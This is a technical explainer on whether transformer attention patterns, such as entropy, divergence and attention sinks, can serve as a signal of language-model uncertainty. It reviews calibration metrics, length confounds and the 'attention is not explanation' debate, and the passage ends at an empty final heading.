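# Attention patterns as a signal to users that a language model is unsure

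## What attention weights are, and what it means for a model to be unsure

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most of today's models use. Each time a transformer produces a token, it assigns weights to the tokens in its context, which includes the prompt, any accompanying documents, and the answer so far. These attention weights set how much each token contributes to the next stage of the computation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read the attention weights and print them over the corresponding words. This makes them a tempting basis for a confidence display that would tell users when to trust an answer and when to check it.

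Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "The museum opened in 1931 and moved to the harbour in 1974" and asks when the museum opened. As the model writes "1931", most of the attention weight might fall on that year in the sentence, a pattern called peaked attention. If the user asks who designed the building, the answer isn't in the sentence, and the weights might spread almost evenly over it, a pattern called flat attention. This report examines the idea that peaked attention is a sign that the model is sure and flat attention is a sign that it is unsure.

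In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), van Dijk suggests that a model's attention may concentrate on informative tokens when it has reliable knowledge, and may be diffuse or fall on the wrong tokens when it doesn't. But van Dijk cautions that concentrated attention reflects confidence, which may be misplaced, and expects some false answers to come with attention concentrated heavily on misleading tokens.

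### One attention step in numbers

A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that run in parallel and compute their own weights. Within a head, every token has three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. The head computes these by multiplying the token's current representation by matrices learned in training. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) compares the query to a request for information. How well the query matches a token's key determines how much of that token's value goes into the result.

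To keep the arithmetic short, take a context of only four tokens, "opened", "1931", "year" and ":", with the model about to write whatever follows the colon. The query comes from the colon, the last token so far. Let it be (2, 1, 0, 1). The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It divides each score by the square root of the vectors' length, here √4 = 2. Then it applies the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to each score and divides by the total:

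weight of token *i* = exp(*q·k<sub>i</sub>* / √*d*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*q·k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d*)

where *q* is the query, *k<sub>i</sub>* the key of token *i*, and *d* the length of these vectors.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, 2) |
| 1931 | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (4, 0) |
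| year | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 1) |
| : | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, and dividing 20.09 by 26.5 gives "1931" its weight of 0.76. Softmax weights are never negative and always sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Here that is roughly (3.13, 0.31), most of it from "1931". If all four scores were equal, each token would get a weight of 0.25 and the output would be the plain average of the value vectors, (1.25, 0.75).

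The division by √*d* matters for any attempt to read weights as confidence. Vaswani and colleagues added it because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training makes hardly any progress. Without the division, the weight on "1931" in this example would rise from 0.76 to 0.96, even with the same query, keys and text. How peaked a head's weights are therefore depends partly on the scale of its scores, and training can produce a different scale for each head.

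The layer then joins the outputs of its heads, mixes them, and passes the result through a feed-forward network, which processes each token's position separately. The next layer repeats the whole process on the output. Mistral-7B, an open-weight model that appears in several of the studies below, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, according to *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). It therefore produces 1,024 attention distributions for every token, or 10,240 for a ten-token answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dimensions for the smaller of its two openly published models. The larger one has 64 layers with 40 heads each, which gives 2,560 distributions per token. In three quarters of the Olmo 3 layers, each head covers only a window of 4,096 tokens, so late in a long conversation most heads cannot assign any weight to a document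 that appeared at the start of the conversation.

A phrase like "the model's attention" obscures the differences between heads. At the same step, some heads can be sharply peaked and others nearly flat. Vaswani and colleagues observed that the heads in their model had clearly learned different tasks, and that many showed behaviour related to sentence structure. A head that links a verb to its subject could peak on the subject whether or not the model is about to get the year right. Anyone who wants a single confidence reading has to choose some heads or find a way to combine them.

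### The other distribution

After the last layer, the transformer applies one more learned transformation and one more softmax, this time over its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, that list has 128,256 entries. The softmax produces the output distribution, in which the *i*-th entry has probability exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*), where *z<sub>i</sub>* is that entry's final score, or logit (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*).

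For the museum question it might give 0.82 to "1931", 0.12 to "The" (the start of a full sentence), 0.03 to "1974" and the remaining 0.03 to the rest of the vocabulary. The 0.82 is the probability that the model writes "1931" next, if it draws from this distribution. The 0.76 in the table is one token's share of a sum of values inside one head. It is not a 76% chance of anything, and another head in the same model could put 0.76 on "opened" while the model goes on to write "1931".

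Attention weights and output probabilities are easy to confuse because both come from a softmax and sum to 1. But many services let the user change the output probabilities separately by setting a temperature, a number by which the model divides its logits before the final softmax. Raising the temperature flattens the output distribution and leaves every attention weight at that step unchanged.

Getting from an attention weight to a statement about confidence takes at least two inferences. The first is that the weight shows how important an input is relative to the others. Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight a direct indication of this, but that claim is disputed. The second is that an answer drawn from a single place is more likely to be right than an answer drawn from many. This would still need an argument even if a peak on "1931" did show where the answer came from.

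### Four things "unsure" can mean

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) notes that uncertainty has no generally accepted definition for generated text. In practice the word covers at least four situations, and a signal that detects one may miss the others.

Several next tokens may be likely even when the answer is not in doubt. In the museum example, the model might begin with "1931" or with "The museum opened in 1931". The output distribution is then somewhat spread out, though both openings give the same year. A warning based on this kind of spread would flag harmless choices of wording.

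A model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous. If the user asks for "the museum's date", 1931 and 1974 are both defensible answers. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the input, so more training data would not remove it. The useful response is to ask the user what they meant.

The model may lack the knowledge, as with the architect. This is epistemic uncertainty, which better data or a better document could in principle reduce. The model's text often shows no sign of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models produce plausible false statements when the honest reply would be "I don't know". Such statements are the usual example of hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source.

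It is hard to establish whether a model knows a fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models trivia questions directly and repeatedly. They counted a fact as known if the answers were consistently right and as missing if they were consistently wrong. They checked this division by steering the models, which means altering their internal activations while they run. Steering cut errors by up to 22% where the fact was known and by less than 8% where it was missing. The difference is in the direction one would expect if the models had the known facts but failed to use them when they made errors.

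Finally, "unsure" can mean that the answer is likely to be wrong. This sense matters most to a user, and it depends on whether the answer matches the world (or the document), which nothing inside the model settles. Suppose the sentence about the museum contains a misprint and the true year is 1913. The question is clear and the document supplies an answer, so the model can give "1931" a probability near 1, with attention concentrated on the right part of the document, and still be wrong. Agnimo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong answer: those that the supplied document does not support, which may still be true, and those that conflict with what the model should have learned in training.

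Confident errors also occur without any misprint. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then added a chatty preamble in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project. The model then answered some of the questions wrongly. For the basic version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of these wrong answers began with a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 or more. For the version tuned to follow instructions, which is the kind people chat with, about 20% began with a token at 0.9 or more. A second preamble, about two students preparing for a test, produced many of the same confident errors. On one set of trivia questions, the overlap for Mistral was 28%, against 5% for randomly chosen errors, which makes the confident errors hard to dismiss as noise.

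*HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, reports that among errors a model made despite having the relevant knowledge, between 9% and 43% were highly certain answers. These figures are not error rates for current products, since the models were fairly small and the researchers worded their prompts to provoke mistakes. They do show that low doubt in the output distribution does not guarantee a correct answer. The experiments did not test whether attention weights would have exposed the same errors.

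### Scoring a doubt signal

Anyone who proposes a signal of doubt has to show that it separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the signal tends to rank right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones.

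A good AUROC does not show why a signal works. In one test by Agnimo and colleagues, on answers that Llama-2-13B wrote from supplied documents, the number of tokens in an answer reached an AUROC of 0.75, higher than every uncertainty estimator they tried. Token count did well because longer answers contained unsupported claims more often. At least one appeared in 85% of the longest fifth of answers, compared with 27% of the shortest fifth. Any attention score that grows with answer length would owe part of its AUROC on this test to length.

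AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration depends on their size, because it is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives a hundred answers 90% confidence each, about ninety should be correct. A system that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. If a system gives every right answer 95% and every wrong answer 90%, its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated if half its answers are wrong. An attention weight, or a measure of how flat a set of weights is, is not a confidence level. Someone has to fit it to answers already marked right or wrong before a screen can show it as a percentage.

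Three other measures could also signal that a model is unsure. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the token it wrote, taken for the first token of the answer or combined over all of its tokens. Disagreement between repeated samples measures how much the answers differ in meaning when the model answers the same question several times. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, and Simhi and colleagues describe it as often unreliable. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Token probability comes from the single run that produced the answer, and Agnimo and colleagues recommend a simple version of it as an efficient baseline, so a display built on attention weights would have to do better than that baseline to be worth using.

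## Measuring how flat or peaked attention is

Before anyone can test attention against token probability, they have to reduce each head's list of weights to a number. The most common choice is attention entropy, which applies Shannon's formula to the weights:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>* log *a<sub>i</sub>*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on token *i*, and the sum runs over all *T* tokens in the context. Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when a single token has all the weight, and its maximum is log *T*, when every token has the same weight.

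In a context of eight tokens, even weights of 0.125 give *H* = log 8 = 2.08 nats. If one token has a weight of 0.93 and the other seven have 0.01 each, *H* drops to 0.39. The seven small weights contribute 0.32 of that, so entropy is sensitive to the tail of the distribution, which can contain thousands of tokens in a real prompt. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives an effective number of tokens, 8 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

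*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) starts from plain entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the entropy by log *T*, which puts every value between 0 and 1. The even weights then score 1 and the peaked ones 0.19. A simpler option is to use only the largest weight, which is 0.125 for the even weights and 0.93 for the peaked ones.

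van Dijk uses attention divergence, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the weights from an even spread. It compares each weight with 1/*T*, and the formula simplifies to log *T* − *H*. Divergence is 0 for the even weights and 1.69 for the peaked ones, so it runs in the opposite direction to entropy. The two always add up to log *T*. As long as every context has the same length they carry identical information, and they come apart when lengths differ.

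None of these measures depends on which token has the weight. In the museum example, 0.93 on "1931" scores the same as 0.93 on "1974" or on a comma. (The same is true of the Wasserstein distance from an even spread as some work on machine translation computes it, with an equal cost for moving weight between any two tokens.)

### Context length

Suppose one token's score, the number that goes into the softmax, is 5 higher than every other token's, and the others all tie. With *T* tokens in total, that token's attention weight is *e*<sup>5</sup> / (*e*<sup>5</sup> + *T* − 1). The weight is 0.60 with 100 tokens but 0.015 with 10,000, even though the gap in scores is the same.

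| Case | Tokens | Largest weight | *H* | *H* / log *T* | log *T* − *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 5 | 100 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 0.55 | 2.09 |
| Lead of 5 | 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.15 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Lead of 9.6 | 10,000 | 0.60 | 4.36 | 0.47 | 4.85 |

Li and colleagues divide by log *T* to remove the growth of entropy with length. Even weights then score 1 at any length, but the score of a head with a fixed lead still rises with length, from 0.55 to 0.99. In the last row, the top token has the same weight as in the first, but both entropy and divergence have risen. These increases suggest opposite conclusions, since higher entropy indicates flatter attention and higher divergence indicates more peaked attention. A user who pastes in a whole report when a paragraph would have been enough can therefore change any of these scores without making the model less sure of its answer.

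Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that, in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, any softmax head that covers the whole context must flatten, given enough tokens. If the highest and lowest scores in a head differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed *e*<sup>δ</sup> / *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. They also prove that every layer has such a limit δ, which holds however long the input is, so every weight shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

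How many tokens that takes varies widely between heads. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of program code and found values of δ between 2.28 and 14.78 across its heads, with an average of 5.69. For a head with the average δ, the formula caps every weight at about 0.07 in a context of that length. For a head with a δ of 14.78, the cap has no effect until the context exceeds 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore rules out sharply peaked attention in only some of the model's heads at the context lengths people actually use.

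Accuracy can suffer when attention flattens with length. Veličković and colleagues also trained a single-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. As the sets grew, its attention spread out and its accuracy fell from 98.6% on 16 items to 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report something similar on real text in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a query, with all the candidate documents in its context. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and the model's success rate fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. The layer's total output shrank by only about 36%, so the later layers still received a substantial signal, but from a blend of wrong documents.

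This makes length a confounder. In a test that mixes short and long contexts, a flatness score could predict errors quite well just by tracking length, much as the token count did for Agnimo and colleagues. The score might still not help identify which of two answers from equally long contexts is wrong.

*SharpDraft* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up text generation, separates the effect of having more tokens from changes in the contrast between the top scores and the rest. Only the contrast could plausibly reflect doubt about an answer. In the retrieval experiment both changed, since the right document's best score fell while the combined effect of its competitors grew.

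#### Models that correct for length

Some models sharpen their attention as the context grows. Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax, multiplies the scores by a learned constant times the logarithm of the context length. A lead of 5 at 100 tokens becomes a lead of 10 at 10,000 tokens, which makes the top weight at that length 0.69 instead of 0.015. When Gollapudi and colleagues trained their model with SSMax, its success rate with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to roughly 17%. In the layer they examined, the right document's share of the attention rose from 0.0018 to only 0.019. The new share is about 190 times an even share, but a search for large absolute weights would have missed it.

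Designers disagree on how much to sharpen attention. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) compare rules in which the multiplier grows as log *T* to the power of ½, 1 or 2. Powers between 2 and 2.5 worked best for Qwen-7B-Chat run beyond its 8,192-token training window, while a small model that learned its own multipliers settled near 0.4 to 0.5. Hayase and Karakida attribute the difference to how many competing tokens have scores close to the top one. Too little sharpening makes the leading tokens indistinguishable, and too much collapses the entropy to zero. *AdaRoPE* (2026) analyzes how the effective number of attended tokens grows with context and shows that heads within one model also differ. A length correction fitted to one model or head may not work for another.

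Sharpening attention also cannot correct wrong scores. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) sharpens attention fully by putting all the weight on the top-scoring item, which makes the entropy exactly 0. The networks it tested were then right only 36.3% of the time on sets of 4,096 items.

Other models restrict which tokens can receive weight. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that if the softmax covers only the *k* highest-scoring tokens, entropy cannot exceed log *k*. With *k* = 64 in a context of 10,000 tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly over all 64 scores only 0.45 after division by log *T*. The sliding windows in Olmo 3 also cap entropy. For such heads, *T* should be the number of tokens that can receive weight rather than the context length.

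### Attention sinks

In many models, the first token usually gets the largest weight, whatever that token is. Such a token is called an attention sink. If a head puts 0.80 on the first of 100 tokens and spreads the other 0.20 evenly over the rest, its entropy is 1.42 nats, or 31% of the maximum, so its attention looks peaked. Dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 shows that attention over the other 99 tokens is perfectly flat.

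The effect of a sink follows from a simple identity. If the sink's weight is *s* and the rescaled weights on the other tokens have entropy *H*<sub>rest</sub>, then

*H* = −*s* log *s* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*) *H*<sub>rest</sub>

When *s* is 0.80, the spread of attention among the other 99 tokens counts for only a fifth as much as it normally would. Moving all of the remaining 0.20 onto one token would lower the entropy from 31% of its maximum to 11%. If the sink's weight instead fell from 0.80 to 0.60, with the rest still spread evenly, the entropy would rise from 31% to 55%. Fluctuations in the sink can therefore easily mask the part of the signal that concerns the content.

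Weights this lopsided are common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. The share was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion one.

#### Why sinks form

By 2019, researchers had described similar patterns in earlier language models, under names such as "null attention". Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, while looking for an efficient way to run models on endless streams of text. They planned to keep only a window of recent tokens in memory. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026), the model broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the window, and keeping four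 of them in memory restored it.

Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant to it. The first token suits this purpose because it is available at every step and has a small value vector, so a large weight on it adds little to the head's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token's key points in a direction that matches most queries, which gives it a high score almost regardless of the text.

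Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations can become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on the sink does almost no mixing. To test this explanation, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the marker that normally opens the input. They also trained small models on different context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens, but strong ones at longer lengths, where there is more to mix. These results fit the explanation well, though they don't rule out that sinks have other functions too.

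Peaked attention is especially hard to read as confidence in one head of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head concentrates its weight sharply on that token, and otherwise it puts its weight on the opening marker. Entropy is therefore low whether the head is active or idle. Rizwan and colleagues use near-zero entropy to detect sinks that have moved away from the first position, while van Dijk treats the same kind of concentration as a sign of confidence.

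#### Removing sinks from the measurement

Discarding the sink's weight from the recorded attention is safer than deleting the opening marker from the prompt. In the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a marker always in first place, deleting it removed the sink but made the model's predictions much worse, raising the average loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Discarding the weight still requires checking where the sinks are, since they don't always fall on the first token. Their strength also changes with the input. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that sinks tend to weaken as the text gets longer, so text length affects an entropy score in a second way if the sinks are left in.

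Some newer designs change the weights themselves. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add a learned constant, exp(*b*), to the bottom of the softmax fraction, as Gollapudi and colleagues describe:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / (Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) + exp(*b*))

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*. The constant absorbs surplus weight that would otherwise go to a real token, and the visible weights add up to less than 1. Suppose 100 tokens have equal weights of 0.002 and the constant takes the other 0.80. Putting those weights straight into the entropy formula gives 27% of the maximum, although they are perfectly even. They need rescaling first. The missing 0.80 is worth recording separately, because it shows how little of the head's weight went to the text.

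Gating acts later, multiplying the head's output by a factor that depends on the input, so a head doesn't need a sink to contribute nothing. Rizwan and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which gating cut the average weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues did not see this effect in the far smaller models they trained. Where gating does work, it complicates a flatness score, because a head can have flat attention while its gate is nearly closed, and the flatness then has almost no effect on the answer.

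A large model may also have fewer attention weights to read than its size suggests. Rizwan and colleagues report that in Kimi K3, an open-weight model with a million-token context window, 69 of the 93 layers replace softmax attention with a fixed-size running summary. Only the other 24 layers produce the weights described here. Some designs also allow negative weights, which must be made positive before entropy is defined. *Integral Transformer* (2025) subtracts the smallest weight from all of them and then rescales. This works, but the result depends on the most negative weight.

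### Differences between heads

Even after accounting for sinks and length, a head's entropy depends heavily on what the head does. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) finds that some heads' entropy always stays below about 0.00001, while other heads' entropy changes from one position in the text to the next. A head that always attends to the previous token is an example of the first kind, and its attention is just as peaked before a wrong answer as before a right one. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) reports that first-layer heads in its small test models typically attend to the previous token.

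Li and colleagues point out that a model may attend to many earlier positions when the next word is predictable, and to only a few premises when a step in a calculation is uncertain. Across 97,995 tokens, they found a correlation of −0.19 between attention entropy and the entropy of the output distribution. If flat attention simply reflected uncertainty about the next token, the correlation would be strongly positive.

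A score also depends on how it combines heads. Two heads in the eight-token context might each put a weight of 0.93 on one token and 0.01 on each of the other seven, but peak on different tokens. Each head has an entropy of 0.39, so their average entropy is also 0.39. Averaging the weights first gives two tokens 0.47 each and the other six 0.01 each, and the entropy of that mixture is 0.99. The first method gives 19% of the maximum entropy, and the second gives 47%.

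Averaging the heads' attention weights before computing entropy can never give a lower value than averaging their entropies, because entropy is concave (Jensen's inequality). The gap grows with the number of heads. If 32 heads each put all their weight on a different token, the average entropy is 0, while the entropy of the averaged weights is log 32, or 3.47 nats. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a model for tables of data, calls averaging the weights first incorrect for finding a head's typical entropy across many inputs. Doing so across heads is legitimate, but it measures the spread within each head combined with the disagreement between heads. Li and colleagues average the weights first, and More and Pawar average the entropies, so their numbers would not be comparable even if they corrected for length in the same way.

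The same arithmetic applies when attention is averaged over the steps of an answer. If each token in the answer attends mainly to a different word in the document, attention is peaked at each step, but the average over the whole answer is flat.

### What a flatness score has to specify

Anyone publishing a score needs to state which tokens it counts, how it combines heads, layers and steps, how it handles sinks, and how it corrects for length. The three scores below differ on most of these points. Li and colleagues designed one to study training, and the other two are meant to detect wrong answers.

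| Choice | van Dijk | More and Pawar | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Prompt and answer so far | All preceding context | All visible positions |
| Heads | Kept separate | Average of entropies | Entropy of averaged weights |
| Layers | All, kept separate | Standard deviation and average across layers | One middle layer by default |
| Steps | Mean over the answer | Mean and maximum over the answer | Each token ranked within its response |
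| Sinks | No removal described | No removal described | No removal in the main measure |
| Length | log *T* − *H* | None described | *H* / log *T* |

More and Pawar call the standard deviation in their score "temporal" dispersion, but at each step it compares the entropies of different layers. It measures how uneven the layers are, not how flat they are, so it would be 0 whether all the layers were equally flat or equally peaked.

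Li and colleagues rank tokens within each response, which avoids comparing contexts of very different lengths. However, every response then has a fifth of its tokens ranked as having the flattest attention, even if the response is entirely correct. This ranking suits a study of training but not a warning system, which has to distinguish one answer from another.

Van Dijk keeps heads separate, so a trained classifier can ignore those whose entropy never changes. But the sinks remain in the data, and the formula still depends on length. Van Dijk checked whether prompt length or answer length alone could predict correct answers on a set of trivia questions, using one small Llama model. Both performed close to chance or pointed weakly in the wrong direction, so length is unlikely to explain the result on that dataset. The check would be much harder to pass on prompts that range from a single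 question to a hundred-page document.

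## Whether attention weights show what an answer depends on

Someone who sees a document with its most-attended words highlighted will probably take those words as the reasons for the answer. The idea that flat attention means doubt also assumes that attention weights show what an answer depends on. Researchers have debated this assumption since 2019. Some of the objections need no experiment because they follow from how an attention head computes its output.

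### What the weights leave out

An attention head passes only a weighted sum of value vectors to later layers. Suppose a user supplies four passages and asks which city a company is headquartered in. For simplicity, assume that each passage has one value vector, with an entry for Lyon and an entry for Turin, and that the head's outputs are the logits for the two cities.

| Passages | Weights | Value vectors | Output | Share of maximum entropy | Probability of Lyon |
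|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four name Lyon | 0.25 each | (4, 0) each | (4, 0) | 100% | 0.98 |
| One names both cities, three name neither | 0.97, then 0.01 each | (2, 2), then (0, 0) each | (1.94, 1.94) | 12% | 0.50 |
| Two name Lyon, two name Turin | 0.25 each | (4, 0) twice, (0, 4) twice | (2, 2) | 100% | 0.50 |

When all four passages name Lyon, attention is spread evenly across them and the answer is almost certain. Putting all the weight on one passage would give the same output, because the weights sum to 1 and the value vectors are equal. When a single passage names both cities, attention is concentrated on that passage, but the two cities are about equally likely as the answer. The first and last rows have identical weights, although the four sources agree in the first and split evenly in the last, so no score computed from the weights alone can distinguish these cases.

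In a real model, each attention head assigns weights to tokens rather than passages, and an answer depends on many heads. But the case in the second row can still occur if an earlier layer has gathered information about both city names at one token, such as the full stop at the end of the sentence.

Different attention weights can give the same output even when no passages are identical. The changes to the weights must sum to zero, so that the weights still total 1, and the changes multiplied by their value vectors must also sum to zero. If each value vector has *d* entries, these conditions give *d* + 1 equations, with one unknown per token. With *d* = 128, a common size, any context of 130 tokens or more allows infinitely many sets of weights that give the same output. However, the head's queries and keys may never produce those other weights, and the debate that began in 2019 was partly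 about this.

Value vectors also differ in length, so a token with a small weight can contribute more than a token with a large one. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to. They did this for the 144 heads of BERT-base, an early transformer that fills in missing words, on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. The separator token that ends each paragraph received very large weights but contributed little, because its vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69). Word frequency was strongly related to vector length, with common words having shorter vectors, but almost unrelated to attention weight. A heatmap of weights would therefore miss how much these short vectors reduce the contribution of common words.

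Including vector length corrects for much of the weight that goes to attention sinks. It doesn't help with the cities, since the value vectors in the first and last rows of the table all have length 4, and the two rows differ in the direction of those vectors.

The direction of a token's value vector also determines whether the token counts for or against an answer. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) rewrites a head's computation as a sum of interactions between features (patterns of activity that represent recognisable properties of the text). Some interactions make an output feature more likely and others make it less likely. A token with the value vector (−4, 0) would make Lyon less likely the more weight it received, but a heatmap would highlight it as brightly as an equally weighted token that supported Lyon.

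### Mixing between tokens, and routes around attention

By the middle layers, a token's representation contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on a word may have little to do with the word itself. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. While the model was processing "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", in a text about a trip to Zambia, one head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in an unrelated remark about having had a real laugh. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and the later head responded to the contrast between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A user who saw only that "a" was highlighted could not have known that the weight depended on this contrast.

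Information can also reach the answer without any attention weight at that step. Each layer adds its result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so information already at the current position carries forward. Attention weights don't show what the feed-forward networks do, either.

Facts recalled from training are the clearest example of how attention weights can mislead. If a user attaches a sales report and asks for the capital of France, the answer comes from the model's parameters. The attention heads must still distribute their weight across the available tokens, and some of it may fall on the report. A heatmap that shows the document's highest-weighted token as the brightest would then highlight part of the report, even if deleting the report left the answer unchanged. More recent attribution methods also try to cover computation outside attention. *Matryoshka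 attribution* (2026), for instance, scores feed-forward components along with attention heads.

### The "attention is not explanation" debate

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. Most of their models had a recurrent network that read each text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

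The first test compared a ranking of the words in each text by attention weight with two other rankings. One came from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in a word's input. The other came from deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the output changed. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and averages about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ for each dataset ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. Agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when a simple encoder that handles each word separately replaced the recurrent network. A recurrent network's representation of one word can contain information from all the others, and the rise suggests that this mixing was largely responsible for the low agreement.

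In the second test, they shuffled a trained model's attention weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small for many texts, even when one word had originally received much of the attention. In one negative film review, much of the weight was on "waste", which seems an obvious reason for the verdict. Different weights that emphasised "was" gave effectively the same prediction, and shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006.

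They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). The weights they found often differed from the originals by nearly the maximum their measure allows. Peaked attention made such alternatives only slightly harder to find, which weakens the case for treating a peak as a sign that the model relied on one piece of evidence. The hospital notes included an exception. When a model judged that a patient had diabetes, moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few specific words are enough to determine the answer.

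Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion don't measure importance perfectly either. If four passages all name Lyon, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so each would count as irrelevant under the deletion test. Some of the disagreement with attention could therefore come from flaws in these measures. Jain and Wallace answer that gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. This is reasonable, although both measures could miss the same redundant evidence.

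Wiegreffe and Pinter responded later in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021), their paper challenged many of the assumptions behind Jain and Wallace's experiments and argued that the experiments had not disproved the usefulness of attention for explanation. The substituted weights are the weakest part of Jain and Wallace's case. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) points out that there are infinitely many possible sets of weights, so it is no surprise that several give the same prediction. The model would never produce the substitutes, so nobody would ever see them as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second model whose attention weights differed as much as possible from those of the first.

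This objection leaves the weak correlations standing, because Jain and Wallace computed them from weights that the models did produce.

#### Removing weights

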